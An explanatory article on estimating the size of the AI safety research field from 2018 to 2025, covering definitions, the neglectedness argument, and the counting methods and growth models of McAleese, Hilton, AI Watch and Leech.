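# How many people research catastrophic AI risk, and how much of AI research is about safety, 2018 to 2025

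## What is being counted, and why do people count it?

AI safety research is research meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Part of it deals with catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or lastingly disempowers humanity. No statistical office counts the people who do this work. Every figure for the size of the field comes from someone's list or educated guess, and depends on the definition that person chose.

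The field grew from some tens of technical researchers around 2018 to about 1,100 people at safety organisations in 2025, and a common wider estimate is "a few thousand". Both later figures appear in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives "a few dozen" people working full time in 2017 and growth of 3,000% over the next eight years, which implies a starting point of about 35. 80,000 Hours wants its readers to join the field, so it has some reason to make the field look small, although the larger figure, "a few thousand", is its own estimate.

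### The terms

Existential risks are the catastrophic risks that would cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss. If someone used a chatbot to help engineer a pandemic that killed a hundred million people, that would be a catastrophe, but humanity could recover from it. An AI takeover that left people alive but permanently without control would be existential. The distinction probably changes headcounts very little, since someone who tests models for dangerous abilities is working on both kinds of risk. Headcounts depend much more on whether they include people working on biased algorithms or the safety of self-driving cars.

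Technical safety research is work on the AI systems themselves. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out from a network's internals how it produces its outputs), robustness (keeping a system working as intended under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) and evaluations (testing what a system can do and tends to do). Non-technical safety work covers policy, governance, strategy, forecasting and advocacy. Many people who do this work are not researchers in the usual sense, so "AI safety researchers" and "people working on AI risk" are different groups, although writers often use the terms interchangeably. Official statistics are stricter. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide to measuring research and development, defines researchers, technicians and supporting staff separately, and distinguishes an organisation's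 own employees from outside contributors.

Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems more able or cheaper to run, regardless of its effect on safety. It can be hard to separate from safety research. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train the model towards the answers they prefer. The technique is meant to make models behave as people want, but it also makes them better products, and developers use it on most leading models. 80,000 Hours lists it as a technical safety approach and says in a footnote that such work may also speed up capabilities. The share of research counted as safety therefore depends on whether people classify research by its purpose or its effects.

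The count also depends on the unit. One full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, so two people working half time count as one FTE but as two in a headcount.

A hypothetical computer science professor spends a third of her time on jailbreaks, the tricks that get a chatbot to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and the rest on machine translation. How much does she add to the number of AI safety researchers?

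- 0, if the count lists safety organisations and adds up their staff, because she works in an ordinary university department.
- 0.33, if the count adds up working time wherever it occurs.
- 1, if the count includes everyone who does safety research.

All three are reasonable, but the choice between them can greatly change the total. A thousand professors like her would add 0, about 330 or 1,000 to a total that is otherwise 1,100.

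Short fellowships also create a gap between headcount and FTE. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that bring new people into the field, estimate that around 2,000 AI safety research fellows will train in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. If each fellowship lasted three months, those 2,000 people would amount to only 500 FTE. A count of everyone who passed through the field in a year could therefore be much higher than a count of the people working in it on any given day.

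### The field when GPT-1 appeared

June 2018 is a convenient start for a yearly series because that is when OpenAI released GPT-1, the first in the line of language models that led to ChatGPT. GPT-1 was tiny by later standards, but most safety researchers now study systems built on its method, which was to train a network to predict text and then adapt it to particular tasks. The field was then a few small groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI worked in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute worked in Oxford, and DeepMind and OpenAI each had a small safety team. The non-technical groups included a couple of centres in Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, founded that year. Much of the technical work concerned idealised agents or systems that learned to play games, since nobody yet had a capable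 language model to experiment on. 80,000 Hours even says that the field "barely existed" before 2017. Anthropic and Redwood Research were founded in 2021, and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research followed in 2023, as did Britain's state-run AI safety institute.

### The neglectedness argument

Most people who have counted AI safety researchers did so because of an argument about where an extra person does the most good. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so a newcomer to a crowded field finds only the harder or less useful ones left. In an early statement of this argument, *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), 80,000 Hours held that more neglected causes should be more effective, all else equal, but said it was not yet sure how much weight to give this.

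The later version has a formula. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that one more person does into a product:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The factors are scale, solvability and neglectedness. Only neglectedness requires a headcount. If N people already work on a problem, adding one more increases the workforce by 100/N per cent, so this factor is proportional to 1/N.

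The whole product is proportional to 1/N only if solvability stays constant as the field grows. A 1% increase in staff must solve as much of the problem when the field has 4,000 people as it did when there were 400. This is the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the total benefit is B = k ln N, where k is a constant, then the value of one more researcher is the derivative, k/N. This is 0.0025k at N = 400 and 0.00025k at N = 4,000, a tenth as much. Equivalently, growing from 400 to 800 people produces as much progress as growing from 4,000 to 8,000, but takes 400 recruits instead of 4,000.

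In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt derived returns of this shape from a simple model of a research field. The model assumes that the field contains many separate problems whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude, with about as many problems that take 10 to 100 person-years as problems that take 1 to 10. It also assumes that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones on average. If people solve the easy ones first, each band of difficulty yields about the same total benefit as the band before it but takes ten times as much work, so every doubling of resources brings roughly the same gain.

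The derivation also requires that no single discovery matter far more than the rest. Someone who thinks alignment has one hard core problem, and that everything else is peripheral, should doubt that AI safety meets this condition. Progress would then not be smooth and predictable, but the case for using 1/N in advance would still hold, because Cotton-Barratt had argued earlier in the same series that the expected benefit of work on a single problem of unknown difficulty also tends to grow logarithmically.

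In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt gives some evidence from other fields. New drug approvals in the United States rose roughly in a straight line while resources grew exponentially, as expected under logarithmic returns, though he grants that other causes may be at work. He also says the rule is least reliable at the very start and very end of a field. He cites a paper in which Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors with the number of all contributors, and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields and a square-root relation in young ones. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of first-rate contributors is only a rough stand-in for progress. AI safety is a young field, and if its returns follow a square root, the value of one more researcher falls as 1/√N, much more slowly than the 1/N implied by logarithmic returns.

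| People in the field (N) | Value of one more, logarithmic returns | Value of one more, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,100 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 3,000 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The values in both columns of the table are scaled to equal 1 at N = 400. Moving from 1,100 people to 3,000, one reading of "a few thousand", divides the estimated value of a newcomer by 2.7 under logarithmic returns and by about 1.7 under square-root returns.

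Some problems fit neither curve because effort below some minimum achieves little. Raising spending on a COVID vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would not have brought it noticeably closer to reaching billions of people, however neglected the project was. If making advanced AI safe needs a large coordinated programme, the first few hundred researchers may achieve little, and a newcomer could contribute more in a bigger field.

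Another objection is that a field may be small for good reason. The essay *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that neglectedness is a weak guide when the other people choosing where to work are well informed, fairly rational and share one's values. They may have stayed away because the opportunities were poor. 80,000 Hours agrees, and says neglectedness is a good sign only where others neglect a problem for bad reasons, such as placing too little value on future generations. Another essay, *Against neglectedness*, argues that the same framework gives neglectedness too much weight.

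Someone deciding whether to work on AI risk at all does not need a very precise value of N, the headcount. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers of his report on power-seeking AI to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070. Their estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, according to 80,000 Hours. The highest is nearly four million times the lowest, and this probability directly affects the estimated scale of the problem. Estimates of the headcount differ by perhaps a factor of three, which makes it by far the most precisely known term in the product. Its precision matters more in narrower comparisons, such as the value of a recruit in 2018 against one in 2025, where the scale of the problem is about the same on both sides and cancels out.

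80,000 Hours usually scores only "direct effort", meaning the work of groups consciously focused on a problem, and leaves out people who contribute to it while working on something else. It accounts for their work under solvability, because where outsiders already do much of the useful work, doubling the direct effort will solve less of what remains. So an analyst may count the professor who works on jailbreaks as 0 in N, provided her work lowers the solvability score.

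### People, papers and money

Other people count safety researchers to hold AI companies to account. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error next to the money going into more powerful systems. This complaint is about safety's share of AI work, which the 1/N argument ignores. The number of safety researchers can rise every year while their share of AI research falls. This may well be happening, since 80,000 Hours says that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both funding and staff.

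Safety's share of AI research is commonly measured in people, papers or money. These measures can give very different results even when every number is right. For example, a company might have 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work on safety. Each researcher costs $1 million a year, and the company spends another $5 billion on computing, all of it to build stronger models. It publishes 20 safety papers and only 20 others, because it keeps its best methods for training models secret. Safety then makes up 50% of its papers, 5% of its researchers and 0.8% of its spending.

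Each measure has its own bias. Counting papers favours academics and companies that publish freely, and it misses most policy work, which usually leads to memos and meetings instead of papers. It also counts a paper on jailbreaks in full, even though its author may spend most of the year on translation. Headcounts give a new graduate the same weight as a leading scientist, and they leave out computing. Spending includes computing and reflects differences in pay, but most companies do not publish a safety budget, and a dollar of salary buys very different amounts of work in a university and in an AI company. The scoring table in 80,000 Hours' framework treats a field with 1,000 full-time staff as equally crowded as one with $100 million a year in spending, which implies $100,000 a person. That rate is workable for a small charity, but AI companies pay some of their researchers millions.

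## How are estimates of the number of researchers made?

People usually estimate the size of the field in one of three ways. They list the organisations and guess how many people at each do relevant work, start from a database of names, or take all of academic computer science and guess what fraction of it helps reduce the risk. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, applied all three for 80,000 Hours. He got 267 technical researchers from the list of organisations, 196 from the database and 580 from the academic method. He then combined these figures, added people in governance and strategy, and estimated the total at "around 400".

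### Listing the organisations

The organisation count is the easiest method to check, because anyone can dispute individual entries. McAleese (2022) posted one, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, in September 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and counted anyone doing that work as a researcher, including engineers and analysts. His figures are in full-time equivalents (FTEs).

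For each organisation he wrote down a low, a middle and a high guess. His sources, from most to least reliable, were:

1. web pages on which an organisation lists its researchers
2. people who worked there, whom he asked
3. publications and forum posts, from which he counted distinct authors
4. LinkedIn's figures for the number of employees

Small groups were fairly easy to count. He put Redwood Research at 12 people, with a range of 10 to 20 and high confidence. The AI companies were harder. For DeepMind, he counted everyone named on papers that the company had tagged as safety work, and for OpenAI he classified the papers himself. An author count doesn't measure how much of the year each person spent on safety. He estimated 20 technical researchers at each company, with upper bounds of 60 for DeepMind and 50 for OpenAI. For Anthropic, he guessed 15, with a range of 5 to 40 and low confidence.

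The biggest entry in McAleese's technical list is "other", with 80 people, or 29% of the total. For this entry, he counted everyone who had posted in the previous six months on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and who didn't work at any of the organisations he had listed. They included independent researchers, graduate students and people in training programmes.

McAleese's middle guesses add up to 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, or 363 in all. He rounded these to 300, 100 and 400. He used the method again in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) and reached a total of about 1,100.

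He got his range for the technical total, 99 to 558, by adding up all his low guesses and then all his high ones. The true number would be near 99 only if he had overestimated almost every group. If his errors were unrelated, many would cancel, and the usual rule for adding independent errors would shrink the range to roughly 200 to 375, with most of the remaining uncertainty coming from the "other" row. But his errors probably are related, because every guess depended on his own idea of what counts as safety work, and if he was too generous at one organisation, he was probably too generous at others. The right range is therefore wider than 200 to 375 but narrower than 99 to 558.

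### How readers corrected the count

In the first version of his estimate, McAleese counted 93 non-technical researchers. A commenter called Mauricio reviewed the list and cut the total to about 42, then added two groups McAleese had left out, which brought it to about 55. McAleese accepted most of the cuts but made his own additions.

| Group | McAleese's first version | Mauricio's suggestion | Final version |
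|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 10 | a few | 10 |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | 10 | 0 | removed |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 5 | 0 | removed |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 10 | at most a few, with the next group | 4 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 5 | (included above) | 3 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | at most a few | 4 |
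| Epoch | 10 | about 3 | 4 |
| GoodAI | 10 | at most a few | moved to technical |
| OpenAI and DeepMind | 10 | no change | 20 |
| Rethink Priorities and Open Philanthropy | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | about 4, in a later comment | 10 |
| Three groups nobody changed | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| **Total** | **93** | **about 55** | **86** |

The final total is only 7 below the first, which understates how much difference the critic made. McAleese removed 40 people from the list and added 33. Most of the 40 were researchers the listed organizations had never had. For example, the Stanford and Berkeley initiatives had no full-time non-technical researchers.

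Most of the remaining gap between 55 and 86 comes from disagreement about three entries. Mauricio had it "on good word" that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, had well under ten researchers focused on safety. McAleese kept his estimate of 10 because he saw a core group of about five, another 20 to 30 people around it and more than 20 publications that year, about half of them on AI governance. He also doubled his estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind from 5 to 10 each after another commenter said that OpenAI had more than five. He gave both estimates a range of 1 to 20 and low confidence.

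The main problem with the technical estimate was double counting. McAleese had a separate row for the Alignment Forum, and Thomas Kwa pointed out that most of its authors were not independent. Four or five of the most prominent posters that year worked at organisations such as DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Conjecture, so McAleese had already counted them. He then went through the authors one by one and arrived at the 80 people in the "other" row. He also lowered his figures for the Center for Human-Compatible AI from 30 to 25 and for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 15 to 10.

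The list kept changing after people had begun to rely on it. In February 2023, after Hilton had published his estimate, McAleese added two university groups, totaling five people, that a commenter had suggested the previous December.

### Starting from a database of names

AI Watch is a public database of people and organisations connected with AI safety, which Issa Rice began building in October 2017. It lists people by name, but Rice built it to track a community, so a headcount taken from it would include some people who aren't researchers. He has no firm criteria for inclusion, but he generally looks for some original public output on AI safety, which can be a paper, a blog post or a Facebook post. He also adds office managers at safety organisations. At companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, he tries to add only the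 safety staff. If he can't tell who they are, he adds everyone at the company.

The effect is large. The table compares McAleese's count for 2022, technical and non-technical together, with the number of names Rice had recorded under the same organisations by June 2024.

| Organisation | McAleese's count, 2022 | Names recorded by Rice, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 | 363 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10 | 185 |
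| Anthropic | 15 | 170 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 10 | 170 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 25 | 122 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 91 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 | 71 |
| Future of Life Institute | 4 | 64 |

Rice lists as many names under OpenAI alone as McAleese counted in the whole field. Growth between 2022 and 2024 explains some of the difference, especially at Anthropic, but not at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Rice's 185 names include board members, advisers and people who left more than ten years earlier. The names under the Future of Life Institute include the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who died in March 2018.

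It is hard to fix this by counting only the people who held a position in a given year, because 6,172 of the 9,061 positions in Rice's summary tables have no end date. Some of these people still hold the position, and others have left without anyone recording it. The tables probably also include some positions outside AI safety, because Rice extended the project to other kinds of organisation in 2018. The subject labels don't help much, because only 49 positions are labelled "technical research".

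Adding up the names under each organisation also counts some people more than once. Paul Christiano, who used to run alignment research at OpenAI, appears under ten organisations. Removing duplicate names would correct the count for him but not for the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who is listed as "Chris" under Anthropic and "Christopher" under OpenAI.

The count can also be too low. According to AI Watch, the people still missing are mostly individual researchers, former employees and interns. The missing individual researchers matter most for a headcount, because they belong to the group in McAleese's largest row.

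Hilton therefore estimated how many FTEs at each organisation worked directly on existential risk, rather than counting every name. He based each estimate on the total staff listed, the staff listed for 2022 and the number of researchers. This gave 196 technical FTEs (90% interval 76 to 536) and 151 in governance and strategy (51 to 359). So his database estimate is another count by organisation, like McAleese's, but it uses Rice's records instead of web pages.

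### Adding a fraction of academia

Both of these methods mostly look for people at organisations known for safety work. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that this makes the field look more neglected than it is, because many academics work on robustness or transparency without ever calling it AI safety. To estimate their contribution, he started with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he put at between 84,000 and 103,000, and multiplied it by a fraction:

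relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that goes to capabilities, and CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, meaning the safety of current systems. S is the share of AI work that goes directly to short-term safety. SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of much more advanced systems.

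Suppose, using invented numbers, that the field has 90,000 academics, 80% of the work is on capabilities, 5% of that capabilities work overlaps with short-term safety, and another 2% of all work is directly on short-term safety. Short-term safety then makes up 6% of all work. If SL is 10%, the relevant share is 0.6%, or 540 people. The estimate is proportional to SL, so an SL of 20% would give 1,080 people and an SL of 1% would give 54.

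Nobody knows the value of SL, and people who work on alignment disagree strongly about it. SL could be substantial if the problems of advanced AI are mostly larger versions of today's problems, but Leech accepted that the relevance of ordinary academic work would be close to zero if they are a different kind of problem. He also applied a separate discount for effectiveness, counting a unit of this academic work as worth 80% less than a unit of work aimed explicitly at advanced AI. The 540 people in the example would then count as 108 dedicated researchers.

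Several commenters thought that even 80% was too small a discount. One argued that alignment probably needs people deliberately trying to solve it, and guessed that the dedicated groups did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. He also noted that Leech had named nine useful academic contributions from two decades, then two from dedicated groups in the previous year that seemed more important. Another commenter said that research done without any thought of existential risk might be 10% less useful, or 98% less. A third pointed out that nobody denies that animal welfare is neglected just because many academics study animals.

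That last objection seems right about neglectedness, but it doesn't settle how many people do useful work. Leech warned readers not to trust his model's average outputs, and later wrote, "Overall I think the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound."

Counts of the dedicated field also differed. Leech found a list of 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, but knew of only 37 of them who worked on safety full time. Leech also found about 110 researchers in a review of the work published in 2019, and an AI safety mailing group with 400 members, nearly all of them junior. AI Watch gave a raw count of 778, with many false positives.

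### Combining the three

Hilton wanted one figure for 80,000 Hours' profile of AI risk. He began with some rules about whom to count:

- He left out people who were still training for a career in the field.
- He included researchers, engineers and other staff who worked directly on technical safety, strategy or governance. He excluded engineers who built systems that safety researchers might use but that had some other main purpose.
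- He counted only time spent on potentially existential risks, and left out work on other harms from AI even where it might help indirectly.
- He left out people working on other problems that affect AI risk, such as conflict between great powers.

He then adapted each source to these rules. For the academic method, he changed Leech's estimate of the relevant share of computer science and added some academics from other subjects. He made only minor changes to how McAleese had sorted the organisations.

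| Source | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| Leech | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

To get a geometric mean of three numbers, one multiplies them together and takes the cube root:

(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

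(151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107

The sum is 419, which Hilton reported as around 400, about three quarters of them technical. Ordinary averages would have given 348 and 111, or 458 in total. The geometric mean is lower because it treats errors as ratios, which makes it the better choice for a quantity that people tend to get wrong by some factor. For example, if the true number is 300, guesses of 150 and 600 are each wrong by a factor of two. Their geometric mean is 300, but their ordinary average is 375 because the high guess is further from 300.

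Hilton also assumed that the uncertainty was roughly lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the headcount follows a bell curve. Under this assumption, the headcount can't be negative and is about as likely to be twice the middle value as half of it, which gives the distribution a long upper tail. His final 90% interval, 200 to 1,000, is lopsided in the same way, extending 200 below his estimate and 600 above it.

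Hilton's inputs don't fit the lognormal assumption perfectly. The mean of a lognormal distribution is always above its median, because of the long upper tail. If the true value is as likely to be below the lower bound as above the upper one, the median is the square root of the product of the two bounds. Three of Hilton's six means are below the medians implied by their bounds. For example, the bounds of 48 and 268 on Leech's governance figure imply a median of 113, but Hilton gives a mean of 100. This hardly affects the result, since combining the implied medians gives a total of 397.

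A bigger problem is that the three inputs are not independent. Rice and McAleese listed many of the same organisations and often worked from the same public information. Leech had looked at Rice's database and at the Alignment Forum, which McAleese also used. Hilton then adjusted all three sources to his own definitions. The inputs could easily share a mistake, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The inputs from AI Watch and McAleese add up to almost the same total, 347 and 348 people, even though one has nearly twice as many people in governance as the other.

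Dependence between the errors in the three technical figures should also widen the interval. The upper end of the combined 90% interval would be about 3.4 times the lower end if the errors were independent, and about 8 times if they were perfectly correlated. Hilton's published interval for the whole field has a ratio of 5, which is between the two and looks reasonable, though he doesn't say how much dependence he allowed for.

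The academic input also fits poorly with Hilton's rules. He wanted to exclude indirect work, but Leech designed his model to capture people who help indirectly. Even after Hilton adapted the model to his definitions, it gave more than twice as many technical researchers as either of the other sources. Leaving it out would lower the total from 419 to about 340.

When 80,000 Hours posted the estimate on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, a commenter objected to counting only those who work "directly" on existential risk. He said that this ignored many researchers whose work was technically indistinguishable from that of the people included, and that telling them they don't count could put them off just as their concern was growing. The first objection is a serious problem for the count, because if two people do the same research and only one of them mentions extinction,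 Hilton's third rule depends on their motives or on how they describe their work.

Hilton allowed for some of this, since he meant his interval of 200 to 1,000 to cover doubts about the definition as well as the facts. Part of the spread therefore reflects different reasonable views of who belongs in the field, and more staff lists would not remove that part. He spent about two days on the estimate and thought more work was unlikely to change anyone's decision.

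Hilton's previous estimate, which took him three or four hours, was 300 people, about two thirds of them in technical research. 80,000 Hours published it in August 2022 in its profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, and replaced it on 19 December with the new figure, which was a third higher. Hilton says that the change reflects a better estimate and not a notable increase in the number of researchers.

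### The people who support the researchers

The 400 leaves out people in what 80,000 Hours calls complementary roles, such as support staff. Hilton estimated their number separately. He calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff at each organisation for which AI Watch had enough data, then used the average ratio to scale up to the whole field. This gave a mean of 770 people, which he published as "around 800", with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357.

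The lower bound would mean one support worker for every 200 researchers, which is hard to believe. The interval is probably so wide because the ratio varied widely between organisations and because Rice's records are unreliable on people's roles. The central estimate is two support workers for every researcher, so including them would triple the field from 400 people to 1,200, a bigger change than switching between any two of Hilton's three sources.

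## How many researchers were there in each year from 2018 to 2025?

AI safety had about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2018, between 200 and 300 in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Non-technical staff grew from perhaps a few dozen to about 500 over the same period, but there is much less evidence for the early years. Estimates for years without a proper count usually come from back-casting, which starts with today's list of organisations and works backwards from their founding dates. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how the organisations grew.

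### Estimates made at the time

The figure of about 30 technical researchers in 2017 comes from a 2022 Twitter thread by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. In the same thread he put the 2022 total at about 100, based on about ten groups with about ten researchers each. He later told McAleese that he had written the thread off the top of his head and missed the last year of growth. By then he had raised his estimate to 300, which he thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Starting from 30 researchers in 2017, the change from 100 to 300 raises the implied growth rate over the five years from 27% to 58% a year.

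In a LessWrong discussion about the size of the field in 2018, one participant reported having counted 37 researchers with a safety focus that September, and another 38 who worked on safety part time. Most of the 37 were concerned with artificial general intelligence and had at least PhD-level training. It isn't clear from the comment whether the 37 include researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If they don't, and MIRI had 10 to 15 researchers, as in McAleese's 2022 estimates, the full-time total was about 50. If the part-timers spent half their time on safety, they would add 19 full-time equivalents.

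The other 2018 figure is also about 50. McAleese attributes it to a Vox article and dates it to 2020, but the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2018) noted the article's appearance in Vox on 21 December 2018. Six days later, a blog called TheWAY (2018) reposted the text, including the figure, as *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*. The article states that "it has been estimated" that around 50 people work full time on technical AI safety, but doesn't name a source. The estimate may come from the September count, in which case the two figures don't confirm each other.

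For 2021, McAleese cites a presentation as evidence that there were fewer than 100 full-time technical alignment researchers. This is probably the *State of AI Report 2021*, an annual slide deck by the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth. They reported that fewer than 100 researchers worked on alignment at seven leading AI organisations. Their figure excludes independent researchers and smaller groups, so the whole field could have had more than 100 researchers.

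In 2022, before McAleese published his count, one forum post gave a range of 100 to 200 technical researchers and another gave about 150. Someone who repeated the range that year admitted they had no great reference for it. They defended it by starting from the *State of AI* slide and allowing for the groups missing from it and some recent growth. So the 2021 and 2022 figures agree at least partly because people used the same slide.

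| Date | Technical researchers | Who estimated it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 30 | Todd, in 2022 | the whole field, from memory |
| September 2018 | 37, or about 50 if MIRI is extra | a LessWrong user | people focused on safety, without 38 part-timers |
| December 2018 | about 50 | unnamed, reported by Vox | people working full time |
| 2020 | at least 37 | Leech | Alignment Forum posters he knew to be full time |
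| 2021 | under 100 | Benaich and Hogarth | seven organisations |
| 2022 | about 100, later 300 | Todd | the whole field |
| 2022 | 100 to 200, and about 150 | two forum posts | the whole field |
| September 2022 | 277 | McAleese | FTEs, including independent researchers |
| December 2022 | 312 | Hilton | FTEs, combining three methods |

The estimates for 2022 rose from 100 to 312 mostly because people searched more thoroughly for researchers, not because the field grew during the year.

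Rice's database records when people started and left their positions, but it is missing too many departures to fill the gaps. Subtracting recorded departures from recorded starts leaves 2,588 positions still filled at the end of 2018, about fifty times the number of full-time researchers in the estimates from that year. The number of new positions recorded also falls from 931 in 2021 to 534 in 2023, when the field was clearly growing. The database's contributors had probably not caught up.

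### The count of September 2025

McAleese repeated his organisation count in September 2025. He looked for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles reports, then visited their websites himself. As in 2022, he guessed the number of FTEs at each organisation.

His first version had 620 technical FTEs at 68 active organisations. Readers found mistakes, including two rows for Apart Research, one with 10 FTEs and one with 40. The corrected version has 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations and about 500 non-technical FTEs at 49. Excluding Apart Research, the largest technical entries in the first version were Britain's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29). The largest non-technical entries were the European AI Office (50) and the Centre for the Governance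 of AI (40).

He also fitted curves to the data from 2010 to 2025. An exponential curve fitted the technical series best, with FTEs growing 21% a year and organisations 24%. At 21% a year, the number of technical researchers doubles every 3.6 years.

### How back-casting produces a growth rate

McAleese's 21% is based on the assumption that each organisation has been its 2025 size since it was founded, which is probably wrong. He assumed this because he had only each organisation's founding year and an estimate of its size in 2025. In his series, Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards, and Anthropic has 40 from 2021, although he had guessed 15 for Anthropic in 2022.

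In 2022 he had used a different model, in which each organisation grew in a straight line from zero to its current size. For an organisation with S FTEs in 2025 that began in year F, the two models give these headcounts for an earlier year Y:

constant size: S

straight line: S × (Y − F) ÷ (2025 − F)

The constant-size model gives 30 people for Google DeepMind in 2018, and the straight-line model gives 30 × 8 ÷ 15 = 16. The table below shows both estimates for every technical organisation in McAleese's first version that existed by 2018. MIRI's technical programme and the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, so their straight lines end in that year.

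| Organisation | Founded | FTEs listed | 2018, constant size | 2018, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 30 | 30 | 16.0 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 2018 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| David Krueger's group | 2016 | 15 | 15 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI | 2016 | 15 | 15 | 3.3 |
| MIRI | 2000 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | 10 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | 10 | 10 | 2.2 |
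| Jacob Steinhardt's group | 2016 | 9 | 9 | 2.0 |
| GoodAI | 2014 | 5 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Four smaller entries | 2011 to 2018 | 10 | 10 | 1.4 |
| **Total** | | **134** | **134** | **44** |

The same list therefore gives either 134 or 44 technical FTEs in 2018. Growth to the first version's figure of 620 is 24% a year from 134, or 46% a year from 44. The field doubles about every three years at the lower rate and in less than two years at the higher one.

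The estimates from 2018, of 37 to about 50 full-time researchers, fit the 44 much better than the 134. Counting the part-timers at half time raises the range to 56 to 71 FTEs, still only about half of 134. For 2015, the straight-line model gives 22, while McAleese's figure was about 50 technical FTEs. A reader who remembered the field that year told McAleese that his figure was too high and that he would have guessed 30 at most. McAleese agreed, and blamed the assumption that organisations had never changed size.

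McAleese's estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 also rose, from fewer than 50 in his 2022 chart to more than 100 in his 2025 chart. He explained that he had added organisations and replaced the straight-line model with the simpler one.

The straight-line model's total for 2018 is about right, but its estimates for individual organisations can be wrong. It estimates 2 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2018, while someone who worked there counted the equivalent of 8 to 11 people on alignment at its Berkeley branch. Small research groups often reach full size within a couple of years and then stay there. The model's other errors must roughly cancel this one in 2018, but they may not do so in other years.

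Both models also miss some organisations that had disappeared before McAleese made his list. He includes three that closed but omits others, such as Ought, which Rice lists as pursuing a research agenda called factored cognition. Leaving out such groups lowers the counts for the early years and makes growth look faster.

### The yearly series

The next table extends both models to every year. The last technical column assumes steady percentage growth from the estimate of 50 in 2018 to McAleese's count of 277 in 2022, and then to McAleese's count of 604 in 2025. It does not use founding dates.

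| Year | Technical, constant size | Technical, straight line | Technical, between counts | Non-technical, constant size | Non-technical, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 134 | 44 | 50 | 182 | 32 |
| 2019 | 134 | 57 | 80 | 212 | 53 |
| 2020 | 154 | 70 | 120 | 227 | 80 |
| 2021 | 264 | 87 | 180 | 253 | 109 |
| 2022 | 406 | 132 | 280 | 294 | 145 |
| 2023 | 542 | 224 | 360 | 382 | 195 |
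| 2024 | 600 | 360 | 470 | 478 | 288 |
| 2025 | 624 | 624 | 600 | 489 | 489 |

The back-cast columns end at 624 technical FTEs because McAleese's printed total of 620 is too low. That total matches the sum of his table without the last two rows.

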